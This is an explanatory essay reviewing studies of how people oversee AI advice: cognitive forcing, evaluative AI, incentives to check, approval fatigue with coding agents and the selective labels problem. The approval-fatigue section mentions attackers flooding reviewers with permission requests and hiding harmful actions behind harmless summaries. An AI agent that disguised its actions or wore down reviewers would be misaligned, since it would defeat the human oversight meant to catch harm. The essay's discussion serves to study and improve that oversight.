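Z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A doctor who diagnoses cancer in 84% of patients who have it and 16% of patients who don't has a sensitivity of about 2 and a threshold of 0. A second doctor, who diagnoses it in 93% of patients who have it and 31% of those who don't, has almost the same sensitivity but a threshold of about −0.5. The second doctor misses fewer cancers but wrongly diagnoses more healthy people.

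People in all three groups that saw a recommendation had thresholds 0.19 to 0.34 lower than people without AI. The drop was largest when an explanation came with the recommendation. People who could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation had about the same threshold as people without AI. Knowing more about the task made people better at spotting themes but did not protect them from the drop. Accuracy was similar in every group.

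Benk and Miller treat the lower threshold as a bias, which seems a little strong because the baseline threshold was 1.16, meaning people were already very reluctant to say yes. A push towards yes could be useful where a missed case is worse than a false alarm. But a hospital would want to choose that push deliberately, and it would not detect it by comparing accuracy alone.

### Making people decide first

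Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes people think before they can use the AI's answer. The idea came from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" interrupt a doctor's first impression. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI-assisted decisions in an online experiment with 199 people.

Participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a photographed meal and replace it with one that had less but tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some designs showed its suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a warning when its confidence was low. The others added one of three kinds of friction: participants had to record their own answer first, wait 30 seconds while being told that the AI was processing the image, or click a button to see the suggestion. Each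 participant tried two of the designs, and some worked without AI for part of the time.

When the AI was wrong, people picked the right ingredient to remove 8% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately, 27% with friction, and 49% without AI. Friction therefore closed a little under half of the gap between seeing the suggestion immediately and having no AI. It cut overreliance on the AI for this choice from 64% to 48%. But for the complete decision, which included the replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could easily be chance. The three kinds of friction did not differ significantly, so there is no good evidence here that recording an answer works better than waiting.

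Across all the questions, including those where the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient to remove 57% of the time with friction and 56% without it. They rated the designs with friction as more complex. On average they trusted and liked these designs slightly less, but the differences were not significant. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they trusted and liked least, so a company that chooses software by asking its staff what they prefer may end up with a design that helps them less in those cases.

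Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Friction cut overreliance on the first choice from 77% to 57% in the half of participants who enjoyed thinking more, and from 50% to 37% in the other half, where the drop was not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that friction mostly helps people who already like to think, and could widen the gap between them and everyone else. The evidence for this is mixed. On the misleading questions, friction raised the share of right first choices by 21 percentage points in the half who enjoyed thinking more and 17 in the other, and both gains were significant. The gap was clearer for the complete decision, where the gains were 9 points and 3 or 4 points respectively. The participants who enjoyed thinking more also trusted and liked the friction less.

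### When people give up the right answer

Recording a judgement first helps only if people keep it when it is right. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this with 48 physicians, 18 of whom were final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer before hearing each recording. The other half classified each sound first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

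The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. They then lowered its accuracy over four blocks of ten cases, from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' final accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In that block, physicians who had judged first were right 52% of the time, barely above chance, while those who had seen the AI's answer first were right 65% of the time.

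In the last block, the physicians who judged first gave up so many right answers after seeing the AI's advice that their final answers were less accurate than their first. Conditions should have been ideal for cognitive forcing, because the AI gave no good advice and the physicians could lose nothing by ignoring it. The accuracy of their first answers did not fall significantly over the four blocks, but their confidence in those answers did fall, and sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the physicians doubted themselves rather than a system with a reported accuracy of 96%. Judging first may have added to this doubt, since it showed them every disagreement with the AI. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly.

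The trial is good evidence that a forced first judgement does not reliably protect people from a failing system, even when they could have done better alone, though few real systems fail so completely or so quickly. It does not establish that forcing does harm. The difference in the last block amounts to a little over one recording per physician, and the two groups were about equally accurate over the whole trial. The researchers also paired each sound in that block with a picture of a different recording, and this mismatch may have affected the result.

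People who change their minds less can still change them in the wrong direction. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), 32 ear, nose and throat clinicians judged patients' voice recordings first and then saw an AI's assessment. Their accuracy rose from 49.8% to 56.8% overall, increasing when the AI was right and falling when it was wrong. They were not clearly more likely to adopt right advice than wrong advice. People can also make too little use of good advice. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes studies in which radiologists who judged first made less use of AI advice, even though the AI was more accurate than they were.

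With a strong AI, it may matter less than expected whether people see its answer before or after forming their own. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 clinicians written cases and a specially instructed version of GPT-4. Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who wrote their own first scored 75% before seeing the AI's and 82% afterward. The difference between the two groups' final scores was not significant, though the trial was too small to reliably detect a modest one. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI's analysis first did significantly better, by 8.9 percentage points. The AI scored 87% alone, so following it was usually a good idea. Clinicians who wrote their own analysis first took about a minute longer per case, on top of roughly ten and a half minutes. The difference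 was a minute and a half when the six participants who had not followed the instructions were excluded.

In the same trial, clinicians who made their diagnoses before seeing the AI's pasted them into the system together with the case, and the AI then tended to repeat them. In a sample of these cases, its list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in the group where the AI went first. This happened even though Everett and colleagues had told the AI to disregard the clinician's answer. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should have the system make its diagnosis before it receives the doctor's, and show it only after the doctor has answered.

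### Evidence without an answer

A doctor who has to decide before seeing the AI's answer gets no help while deciding, and afterwards gets reasons only for the AI's answer. Miller imagines a friend called Bluster, who always announces the best decision and then defends it. Miller points out that cognitive forcing, such as making the doctor decide first, only makes Bluster pause before speaking. Miller would rather consult a friend called Prudence, who asks what you have in mind and then offers evidence for and against it.

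Miller uses the term "evaluative AI" for software that works like Prudence. For the mark on the back, it would set aside unlikely conditions and leave perhaps three, including melanoma. The doctor could choose any of them and see the findings for and against it. An ordinary explanation might show why basal cell carcinoma is more likely than melanoma, but would not include the best case for melanoma.

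Le and colleagues built such a system using weight of evidence, a measure of how strongly a finding supports a diagnosis:

Weight of evidence = log (probability of the finding if the diagnosis is right / probability of the finding if it is wrong)

A positive weight supports the diagnosis and a negative weight counts against it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40% of basal cell carcinomas bleed and 10% of other marks do. Bleeding then has a weight of log 4, or about +1.4. If 10% of basal cell carcinomas have recently changed colour and 30% of other marks have, the colour change has a weight of about −1.1. The two weights add up to +0.3, which is very weak support. A doctor who saw only the bleeding would think the evidence much stronger. Adding the weights assumes that the findings occur independently, which is often untrue in medicine. The doctor can also disregard a finding, such as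 thick hair around the mark, that has a high weight for a bad reason.

In a test of the system, members of the public classified house prices as low, medium or high. People who saw the evidence for all three options were more accurate and overrelied less on the AI than people who saw a recommendation and the evidence for it. But they were also slightly more likely to reject the AI's judgement when it was right. Benk and Miller found no such gain in accuracy with word puzzles. In their study, people who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who got only a recommendation.

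Evidence for a single answer can make it more persuasive whether or not it is right. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians whose own answer was wrong adopted the AI's right answer 77% of the time when it came with a supporting citation and 34% when it did not. But physicians whose own answer was right resisted the AI's wrong answer 35% of the time when it had a citation and 92% when it had none. Answers with citations may also have differed in other ways, but the gap is large.

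Experts under pressure, however, may do better with a recommendation than without one. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of time-critical medical events, summarised information alone did not significantly improve diagnoses, but the same information with recommendations improved decisions. Recommendations that conflicted with people's first idea often made them reconsider it.

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) found something similar with 228 critical care physicians. The physicians chose combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The AI offered one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. The researchers chose complex cases in which the AI's advice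 was often poor.

| What the physicians saw | Share of decisions that experts rated optimal |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 47.1% |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% |

The only significant difference was between showing one recommendation and showing options to avoid. Still, physicians shown one recommendation clearly did better than if they had always followed it, which would have led to an optimal treatment only 31.8% of the time. They chose the recommended treatment more often than unaided physicians did, whether it was good or bad. But when it was bad, they often chose a treatment one step away from it, such as one with slightly more fluid, and these treatments were much more likely to be optimal than those further away. Several physicians who were shown a list of options found it confusing. One wrote, "It is frustrating to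 get opposing recommendations with similar confidence."

The type of decision probably matters. A physician can keep the useful part of a poor treatment plan and adjust the dose, but a heart sound is either normal or abnormal, so the physician can only accept or reject the AI's answer. Miller proposes evaluative AI only for important, fairly rare decisions for which a person is accountable and has time to explore. A hospital that screens thousands of marks a week would need something faster. People might also ignore the evidence that evaluative AI gives them, just as they ignore explanations.

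### Help before the decision

Support during the process is meant to make the person's own reasoning easier instead of completing it for them. Zhang and colleagues tested it with 32 professional pilots, who had to choose an alternative airport in three emergencies in a flight simulator. All the pilots had a table of nearby airports, with weather, runways and distances. Eight had only this table. For another eight, the system also recommended up to three airports once an emergency began. For a third group of eight, it recommended none but highlighted possible problems at each airport throughout the flight, so pilots could keep a backup plan in mind. The last eight had both the recommendations and the highlighting.

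In the most revealing scenario, Hamburg airport closed and the system recommended Hanover, a seemingly sensible choice, without taking into account traffic from other Hamburg flights that would also divert there. One of the eight pilots with only the table chose Hanover without thinking about traffic. Six did so with recommendations alone, four with highlights alone and three with both. Only the group with recommendations alone did significantly worse than the table group. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) reports that highlights led to less overreliance than recommendations, but a difference of two pilots is too small to establish that.

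Highlights can also mislead people. The system marked slightly wet runways in red, including Berlin's. Pilots knew the water was harmless, but some still found the red hard to ignore and looked at Hanover instead.

The effect on time was more encouraging. When a passenger had a heart attack, pilots with both highlights and recommendations decided 82 seconds faster than pilots with recommendations alone, although the statistical evidence is weak. Many of them had already settled on Casablanca in case of an urgent problem, and the recommendation confirmed it. The advantage was less clear after an engine failure, because the pilots spent several minutes dealing with the engine, and by then the aircraft was somewhere else.

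Afterwards, 30 of the 32 pilots said the best thing about the system was having so much information in one place, which even the version without AI provided. Before a hospital decides how to present a diagnosis, it should find out which part of the work its doctors find difficult. Zhang and colleagues describe a system by Lindvall and colleagues for pathologists, whose main difficulty was finding small tumours in enormous images. The system takes pathologists to areas that might contain a tumour, but doesn't show how it classified each area. It has a low threshold for flagging an area, so a pathologist who finds nothing in the flagged areas can be fairly sure the rest of the image is clear.

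### When a forced first judgement can help

Whether forcing improves decisions overall depends partly on how often the AI is wrong:

Change in accuracy = e × g − (1 − e) × l

Here e is the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, g is the accuracy people gain in those cases, and l is the accuracy they lose in the other cases by rejecting good advice. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, e was 25% and g was 19 percentage points for the choice of ingredient to remove. Accuracy on that choice rose by about 1 point overall, so l must have been about 5 points. With the same g and l, an AI that was wrong in only 10% of cases would have lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. Gains and losses would balance if the AI were wrong in about one case in five. These figures are rough and come from photographs of meals, but they show why a hospital should not assume that more friction is better.

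Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to help, such as when the AI is uncertain. That would raise e when people have to judge first and save time in the other cases. It would miss cases where the AI is confident but wrong.

People also need a good reason to keep their first answer when the AI disagrees. The physicians in the heart-sound trial had seen an impressive accuracy figure for the AI but no comparable figure for themselves. A record of who had been right in earlier disagreements would have given them a better basis for deciding. A rule that a disagreement leads to another test or a second doctor might also have helped, because one person would not have had to decide alone whether to back down. People also need time to enter a correction.

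Above all, the person has to be able to detect the AI's error. Forcing is most likely to work where people know something that the AI does not, as the pilots did about the traffic at Hanover. If the melanoma looks like basal cell carcinoma to the doctor too, the doctor will record the wrong diagnosis, the system will agree, and both the doctor and the patient will feel reassured. A biopsy would reveal the mistake, but changing the order of the two answers would not.

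## Time, effort and incentives to check

A doctor who could recognise the melanoma still has to look closely enough to do so, perhaps with thirty other patients waiting. Anyone who decides whether to check an AI's answer is weighing some time now against a chance of avoiding a loss later. Checking pays the decision-maker when

e × d × L > c

Here e is the chance that the AI is wrong, d is the chance that a check finds and fixes the error, L is the loss the decision-maker bears if the error stands, and c is the cost of checking.

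Take the council office again, where an AI system proposes hardship grants. Suppose a wrong award causes £500 of trouble, all of it for the handler, and a check takes £20 worth of the handler's time and fixes 60% of errors. If the system gets one award in ten wrong, a check is worth 0.10 × 0.6 × £500 = £30, so the handler should make it. If the system gets one in fifty wrong, a check is worth only £6, so the handler should approve the award without checking. Checking breaks even at an error rate of about one in fifteen.

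A person who stops checking a very good system may be acting sensibly. Checking 100 awards from the better system would cost £2,000 and save about £600.

The handler has less reason to check when somebody else bears most of the loss. If the handler bears only a fifth of it, L falls to £100. A check is then worth £6 to the handler at the higher error rate and £1.20 at the lower one, and they would have no reason to check unless the system were wrong a third of the time. The whole loss is still £500, so at the higher error rate each skipped check saves the handler £20 but costs £30 on average, £24 of which falls on the council and the applicants. Telling handlers to be careful changes none of these numbers, though blame or legal liability could raise their share of the loss.

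Time, effort and incentives only partly explain whether people check. Many check because they take pride in careful work, or would be ashamed to send somebody the wrong letter. Habit can also keep a handler reading every file, or keep them clicking "approve". The students in Skitka's study could have checked their aid by glancing at a gauge on the same screen, but they still followed most of its wrong instructions.

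The model also assumes that the handler knows e. In practice, handlers have to guess it from experience, and a handler who never checks sees few of the system's errors. The average can also mislead about a particular file. If a file obviously has a page missing, the handler should check it however good the system's record is.

Handlers also reverse some correct awards by mistake, which the model leaves out. If they reversed only 5% of the correct awards they checked, the average gain from a check at an error rate of one in ten would fall from £30 to £7.50, which is less than the cost of their time.

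### Better systems get less scrutiny

If people weigh effort against benefit in roughly this way, they will check a better system less. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, modeled this idea formally and tested it on recruiters. In the model, a recruiter sees a machine's score for a candidate and can either follow it or spend effort to find out for certain whether the candidate is good. The recruiter investigates only when the chance that following the score would be a mistake is greater than the effort required, on a scale where a correct decision is worth 1. A more precise machine gives more clear-cut scores, so the recruiter investigates fewer candidates.

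A better machine can therefore produce worse decisions. A recruiter with a useless machine investigates everybody and is always right, while one with a perfect machine is always right without any effort. With any machine in between, the recruiter sometimes follows a wrong score.

Dell'Acqua's result that a more accurate AI can lead to worse decisions depends heavily on the assumption that effort always reveals the truth. Suppose a recruiter investigates only when doing so would raise accuracy by more than 5 percentage points. If the machine is wrong 15% of the time, the recruiter investigates and the final decisions are 100% accurate. If it is wrong 4% of the time, the recruiter does not investigate and the decisions are 96% accurate. But if investigation fixes only 60% of errors, the recruiter and the weaker machine together reach 94%, and the better machine leads to more accurate decisions.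 Dell'Acqua chose the assumption to keep the mathematics simple and argues that the basic tension remains without it. It can, but an employer would need to know how good its recruiters' checks are before worrying that its AI is too accurate.

Dell’Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters at their usual hourly rates. Each judged 44 applications for a software job on mathematical ability alone. The applications described real people whose maths scores Dell’Acqua knew from an international survey of adult skills. One group of recruiters had an AI that was right about 85% of the time, another had one that was right about 75% of the time, and Dell’Acqua told them these figures. A third group received perfect predictions and a fourth had no AI. The recruiters practised on 12 applications with feedback, then judged the other 32 without it, for a bonus of up to $20 depending on their accuracy.

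Recruiters with the better of the two imperfect systems followed it more often and spent less time on each application. They also opened fewer sections, though that difference was less clear. This is good evidence that people adjust their effort to what they believe about the AI.

The evidence about accuracy is much weaker. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculated from the published regressions that recruiters were right about 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker system and 74.4% with the better one. The one-point gap between the two systems could easily be chance. The difference between them was statistically significant only on a ten-point score that also counted the recruiters' confidence.

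Dell'Acqua concluded that employers may sometimes get better results from lower-quality AI. But Collins points out that recruiters with the better system would have scored 85% if they had followed all its recommendations. They scored 74.4%, so they must have rejected at least one in eight of its correct recommendations. They put in less effort and still overruled the system too often. The more experienced recruiters did better with the weaker system, but worse with the better system and with the perfect predictions, because they were more inclined to overrule the AI.

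Collins also noticed that one group read that the better system had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other read that the weaker system had performed "well" and made "some". The stronger praise may have reduced people's effort more than the accuracy figure did. If so, an employer could keep the better system and describe it less enthusiastically.

### Paying people to be right

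If people check too little because they bear too little of the loss, paying them for accuracy should help. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,784 people recruited online. Each person judged whether an AI had taken the right greenhouse gas figure from each of ten tables in company reports. The researchers wrote the AI's answers themselves and counted only the last seven tables, where four of the answers were wrong. Half the participants could win a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they were among the most accurate 10%. Independently of the bonus, half had to type in the right figure whenever they marked the AI's figure as wrong.

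The bonus had no meaningful effect. It averaged 7.5 pence per eligible participant for roughly nine minutes' work, so L barely changed. Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach, or that people may already have been doing their best on a hard task.

Their results for different kinds of error support that last explanation. Participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of those where the AI had taken a figure from the wrong year or category. But they caught only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. If participants did not know those rules, paying them more would not help them recognise the errors.

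People who had to type a correction marked fewer figures as wrong than people who only had to click, and they let more of the AI's errors through. The checking model predicts this when disagreeing takes more effort than agreeing. But the people who typed also raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy was no worse, at 68% against 66%. That small advantage disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between participants.

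Whether employers should make disagreement as easy as possible depends on how often the AI is right. In the tables that counted, more than half of the AI's answers were wrong, and discouraging people from flagging errors should do the most damage when errors are that common. With an AI that was right nine times in ten, the same changes in behaviour would have raised accuracy, because there would have been many more right answers to protect from false alarms. An employer might still want to avoid the typing requirement where a missed error is much worse than a false alarm.

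People's attitudes towards AI predicted their performance better than anything else Beck and colleagues measured, including age and sex. Some participants had answered six questions about AI and automation a week earlier. The more sceptical ones caught more of the AI's errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more of its right answers. The AI's high error rate again favoured the sceptics, so a company that staffed its review team with sceptics might do worse if its AI were usually right.

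The AI's first three answers were all wrong for half of the participants and all right for the other half. This also made no meaningful difference to how they treated the next seven answers. Nobody told them which answers had been wrong, so some may not have noticed.

Larger stakes had a clearer effect in another experiment. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right about half of the reviews. Everybody judged eight reviews under each of three payment schemes:

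| Scheme | Payment | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus only | $0.50 for each right answer | The baseline for comparison |
| Bonus and fine | $0.50 for each right answer, minus $0.80 for each wrong one | First judgements took 40% longer, but accuracy barely changed |
| Time limit | $0.50 for each right answer within 30 seconds | People relied on the AI more when it was wrong, and accuracy fell slightly |

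The fine raised the difference between a right and a wrong answer from $0.50 to $1.30 and applied to every review, whereas the bonus in Beck and colleagues' experiment was a small prize that nine in ten people could not win. Haduong and Smith also tested every scheme on the same people, who could therefore notice the difference between schemes. These features probably explain why the fine had a visible effect, although the two experiments also differed in their tasks and participants.

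The two experiments may disagree less than they seem to. Haduong and Smith found that money changed how long people took. Beck and colleagues found that money didn't change how well people did, and that the fine made little difference either. People can tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones only about 55% of the time, so extra thought could achieve little. In the checking model, the fine raised L and people responded with more effort, but d stayed close to zero. Nobody has yet shown what a serious fine would do on a task where careful people can find the errors.

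A shortage of time doesn't fully explain the harm done by the time limit. People took about 30 seconds per review without a limit, so a 30-second limit should have been nearly enough. But with a countdown on the screen, they averaged 20 seconds. One person said they had simply gone along with the AI on the timed reviews.

### Approval fatigue

The checking model describes a single decision, but many people now have to make one after another. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages, and often asks for permission before a step that could do damage. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an article about Anthropic's agent for writing software, describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve after many such requests.

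*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) explains why this kind of checking is so hard. The user has to supervise the agent while trying to do their own work. To judge a request, they need to know what the agent is trying to do, what it has already done, and what could go wrong next. The agent produces this information faster than anyone can read it. Developers therefore take shortcuts, assuming that the agent will do what its plan says or that code is right because it passes its tests. The paper draws on earlier research rather than a new experiment, but Anthropic's published figures fit its account.

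Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are for routine and harmless commands, so a high approval rate does not show that people have stopped reading them. More worryingly, when one request partway through a test session showed an obviously dangerous command in place of the real one, only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

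Real users may do better than the testers, who were not working on their own projects and so had almost nothing to lose. The testers who reached 50 requests may have been clicking fastest from the beginning, which would make fatigue look worse than it is. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that people do the job badly, because it published the figures to explain why it was replacing most of these requests with an automated check. Even so, 5% is a very low rate for commands chosen to be clearly dangerous.

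Real users also have many more requests to get tired of. According to Anthropic's economic research, Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Its requests can amount to hundreds of security decisions a day. In response, 62% of users have either used a mode that skips permission requests or told the agent to stop asking about a kind of command.

This is unsurprising under the checking model. Suppose one request in a thousand is dangerous, a dangerous one would cost the user £5,000, and careful reading catches 60% of them. Reading a request carefully is then worth £3 on average. That might justify a minute or two, but a developer who spent two minutes on each of 200 requests would need more than six and a half hours a day, which training or goodwill would not make feasible.

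By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. Some of these rejections probably happen because the user has thought of something better, so the figure does not measure how often the plans are wrong. A plan is also a much better thing to check, because one reading covers many steps, the user knows what they want, and they can change course before the agent has done anything.

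*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes several alternatives to constant approval, including reviewing plans, flagging irreversible actions, having the agent report uncertainty, and letting people modify a proposed action or redirect the agent partway through a task. Amazon's agent platform, for example, asks for simple confirmation of straightforward actions and hands control back to the person when they need to change details or add information. Flagging irreversible actions identifies the requests with the largest L, so people can reasonably ignore many of the others.

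A plan is not enough, because an agent may depart from it or meet something unexpected. The same document warns that attackers may wear reviewers down with requests or hide a harmful action behind a harmless-looking summary. Even a well-rested reviewer would miss the harmful action if they read only the summary.

### Twice as much code and less reading

Less checking does not always make the results visibly worse. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. By April 2026, the average had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests per developer per month. The researchers could confidently link about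 a 1.5-fold increase to each developer's own use of AI, but could not tell how much of the rest was also due to AI.

The amount of code grew much faster than the number of people reviewing it, and each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped mainly by using AI to review the changes too.

| | Before the target or early in the study | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
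| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. It looks as though each reviewer had a fixed amount of close attention to give and approved the remaining pull requests without careful review.

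Yet the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If the missing reviews had been catching many serious errors, some sign of it should have appeared in these figures. Perhaps many of the old reviews had never been worth the time they took, or the automated reviewers were catching the same problems. Either would count as a success by the standard of decision quality, so a skipped check is not necessarily a failure.

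But developers reverse a change only after somebody notices that it is bad, and fewer people were now reading the code. Counting reversals also misses undiscovered security holes and code that works today but will be difficult to change next year. And although the share of changes reversed stayed constant, developers made more changes, so the number of reversals per developer rose about 1.4 times. He and his colleagues see evidence against a sudden drop in quality but say they cannot rule out slower damage, which seems right. Other companies may not do as well, because this one paid for unlimited use of AI tools and had a lot of new code, where the tools help most.

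He and colleagues compared changes at this company by the same developer, in the same month and of similar size. Those written with AI got slightly more comments and were about as likely to have a human review, so reviewers were not simply more lenient with AI. The extra volume seems to have reduced the attention they gave to all changes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found something similar across 224 organisations. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for changes made with AI, and to 46% for other changes. Unlike at the first company, people in these organisations reviewed AI changes less often than other changes, typically by about 8 percentage points. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, most pull requests that people made with AI closed without any explicit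 review.

### Volume, time and ease of disagreement

An employer can respond by asking for fewer but more careful checks. Suppose a reviewer has 30 hours a week for 600 cases, or three minutes per case, and the AI is wrong in 60 of them. Suppose also, using invented but plausible figures, that the reviewer fixes 10% of errors with a three-minute glance and 60% with a careful twelve-minute check.

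| How the reviewer spends 30 hours | Errors fixed out of 60 |
|---|---|
| A glance at all 600 cases | 6 |
| A careful check of 150 cases chosen at random | 9 |
| A careful check of 150 cases in which the AI is wrong twice as often as usual | 18 |

The last option is the best, but the office has to admit that nobody will look at 450 cases, 30 of which are wrong. Many organisations would rather record that a person approved all 600. He et al. recommend deciding in advance which changes can go through without human review, and keeping track of the code that people no longer read. The reviewer should also check some of the other cases at random, in case the office has misjudged where the errors are. Placing known errors among the real cases could show whether a glance misses as many as assumed in the table.

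How long reviewers spend on each case depends partly on what their employer rewards. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) argues that under time pressure and productivity targets, questioning the system can come to seem more effort than it is worth. If a manager counts only closed cases, every careful check lowers the reviewer's monthly figure. Spatola and colleagues suggest setting targets for how much people review, and how thoroughly, alongside targets for output. Review targets would need careful design, because a reviewer with a quota of comments can easily write "looks good" on everything. Removing a visible countdown from the screen would be simpler, and Haduong and Smith's experiment suggests that this might help even if the deadline stayed the same.

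In the council's redesigned job, handlers must give a reason for departing from the system's proposal but not for accepting it, a rule much like Beck and colleagues' typing requirement. This will probably make them accept more proposals, good and bad. The council may be happy with that if the system is much more accurate than the handlers. If it is worried about missed errors, it could let handlers flag an award with one click and pass it to a colleague to correct, as Beck and colleagues suggest. It could also ask for reasons in a random sample of cases, whether or not the handler accepted the proposal, so that handlers could not avoid the extra work by agreeing with the system.

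## Feedback on consequences and on one's own judgement

A council handler who gives reasons for a decision may never find out whether it was a good one. Suppose the AI system proposes paying a hardship grant, and the handler refuses because the applicant's payslip looks out of date. The handler could then learn three things.

| What the handler could learn | In this case | Why the news often fails to arrive |
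|---|---|---|
| What happened afterwards | Whether the applicant fell behind with the rent | It takes months, and nobody tells the handler |
| How good the judgement was | Whether a careful colleague with the same file would also have refused | Nobody rereads a file unless somebody complains |
| Whether the correction changed the AI | Whether the system now notices old payslips | Corrections may sit in a database that no developer reads |

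Hackman and Oldham valued feedback because it motivates people, but people also need it to correct their mistakes. A handler can learn how a case turned out without learning whether their judgement was sound or whether the system's errors were fixed. For example, refusing an applicant who later lost their flat may have been sensible if nothing in the file suggested that this would happen. Even a correct refusal doesn't help the next applicant if the system keeps misreading old payslips.

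Outcomes are a noisy measure of judgement. Suppose one handler gets 80% of cases right and another gets 70%. If each learns the outcomes of only 20 cases, the weaker handler will do at least as well as the stronger one more than a quarter of the time. By the time enough results have come in, the office may have updated the system, and what the handlers have learned about when to trust it will apply to the old version.

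### Outcomes that nobody sees

In the council's redesigned job, handlers get a monthly report on which of their awards changed on appeal. This is much better than no feedback, but people appeal when they get too little money and hardly ever when they get too much, so a handler who learned only from appeals would rarely find out which awards were too generous.

Lenders have the opposite problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that wanted to know whether AI could improve on its loan officers. The company had repayment records only for the people its officers had approved. It could therefore check who was right when an officer had approved a loan that the AI would have refused, but not when an officer had refused a loan that the AI would have approved, because that loan was never made. Statisticians call this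 the selective labels problem.

A loan officer learning from experience hears about the approved borrowers who default but never about the rejected applicants who would have repaid, so experience will tend to make them too strict. D'Amour points out that the lender bears most of the cost of defaults, while applicants bear most of the cost of mistaken rejections. The lender therefore has little reason to look for mistaken rejections.

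*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the problem affects many decisions that screen people in or out. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from hiring, child welfare, medical testing, financial audits and content moderation. A separate difficulty, according to *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), is that decisions can change the outcomes that people later use to judge them. For example, if a grant pays the rent, the applicant avoids arrears, and their file then looks like that of someone who never needed the grant.

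A lender could estimate the missing outcomes from approved applicants whose records resemble those of the refused ones, but the estimates may be wrong if an officer refused somebody because of an evasive answer that nobody wrote down. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that such unrecorded information makes the missing outcomes even harder to deal with, because the refused applicants may differ from the approved ones in ways the records don't show.

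Chance offers a way round part of the problem. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, proposed choosing at random which cases come with AI advice, while a person still makes every decision. Suppose a lender does this with 2,000 applicants and gets these invented results:

| | Without AI advice | With AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 540 | 570 |
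| Approved and defaulted | 60 | 50 |
| Refused | 400 | 380 |

Per 1,000 applicants, officers with advice approved 10 fewer people who defaulted and 30 more who repaid than officers without it. Because applicants were randomly assigned, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would repay a loan, so officers with advice must also have refused about 30 fewer of them. The advice therefore prevented about 40 mistakes per 1,000 applicants, even though nobody knows how many good borrowers either group of officers refused. This calculation assumes that the advice affects repayment only through the officer's decision, which could be false if officers told borrowers how the AI had rated them.

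Ben-Michael and colleagues used the method on about 1,900 court hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether an arrested person must deposit cash to be released. In about half the hearings, the judge saw a recommendation that a formula produced mainly from the person's age and criminal record. Decisions differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge did not see it and in about 25% when the judge did. Seeing the recommendation therefore changed some decisions, but it did not make decisions significantly more accurate.

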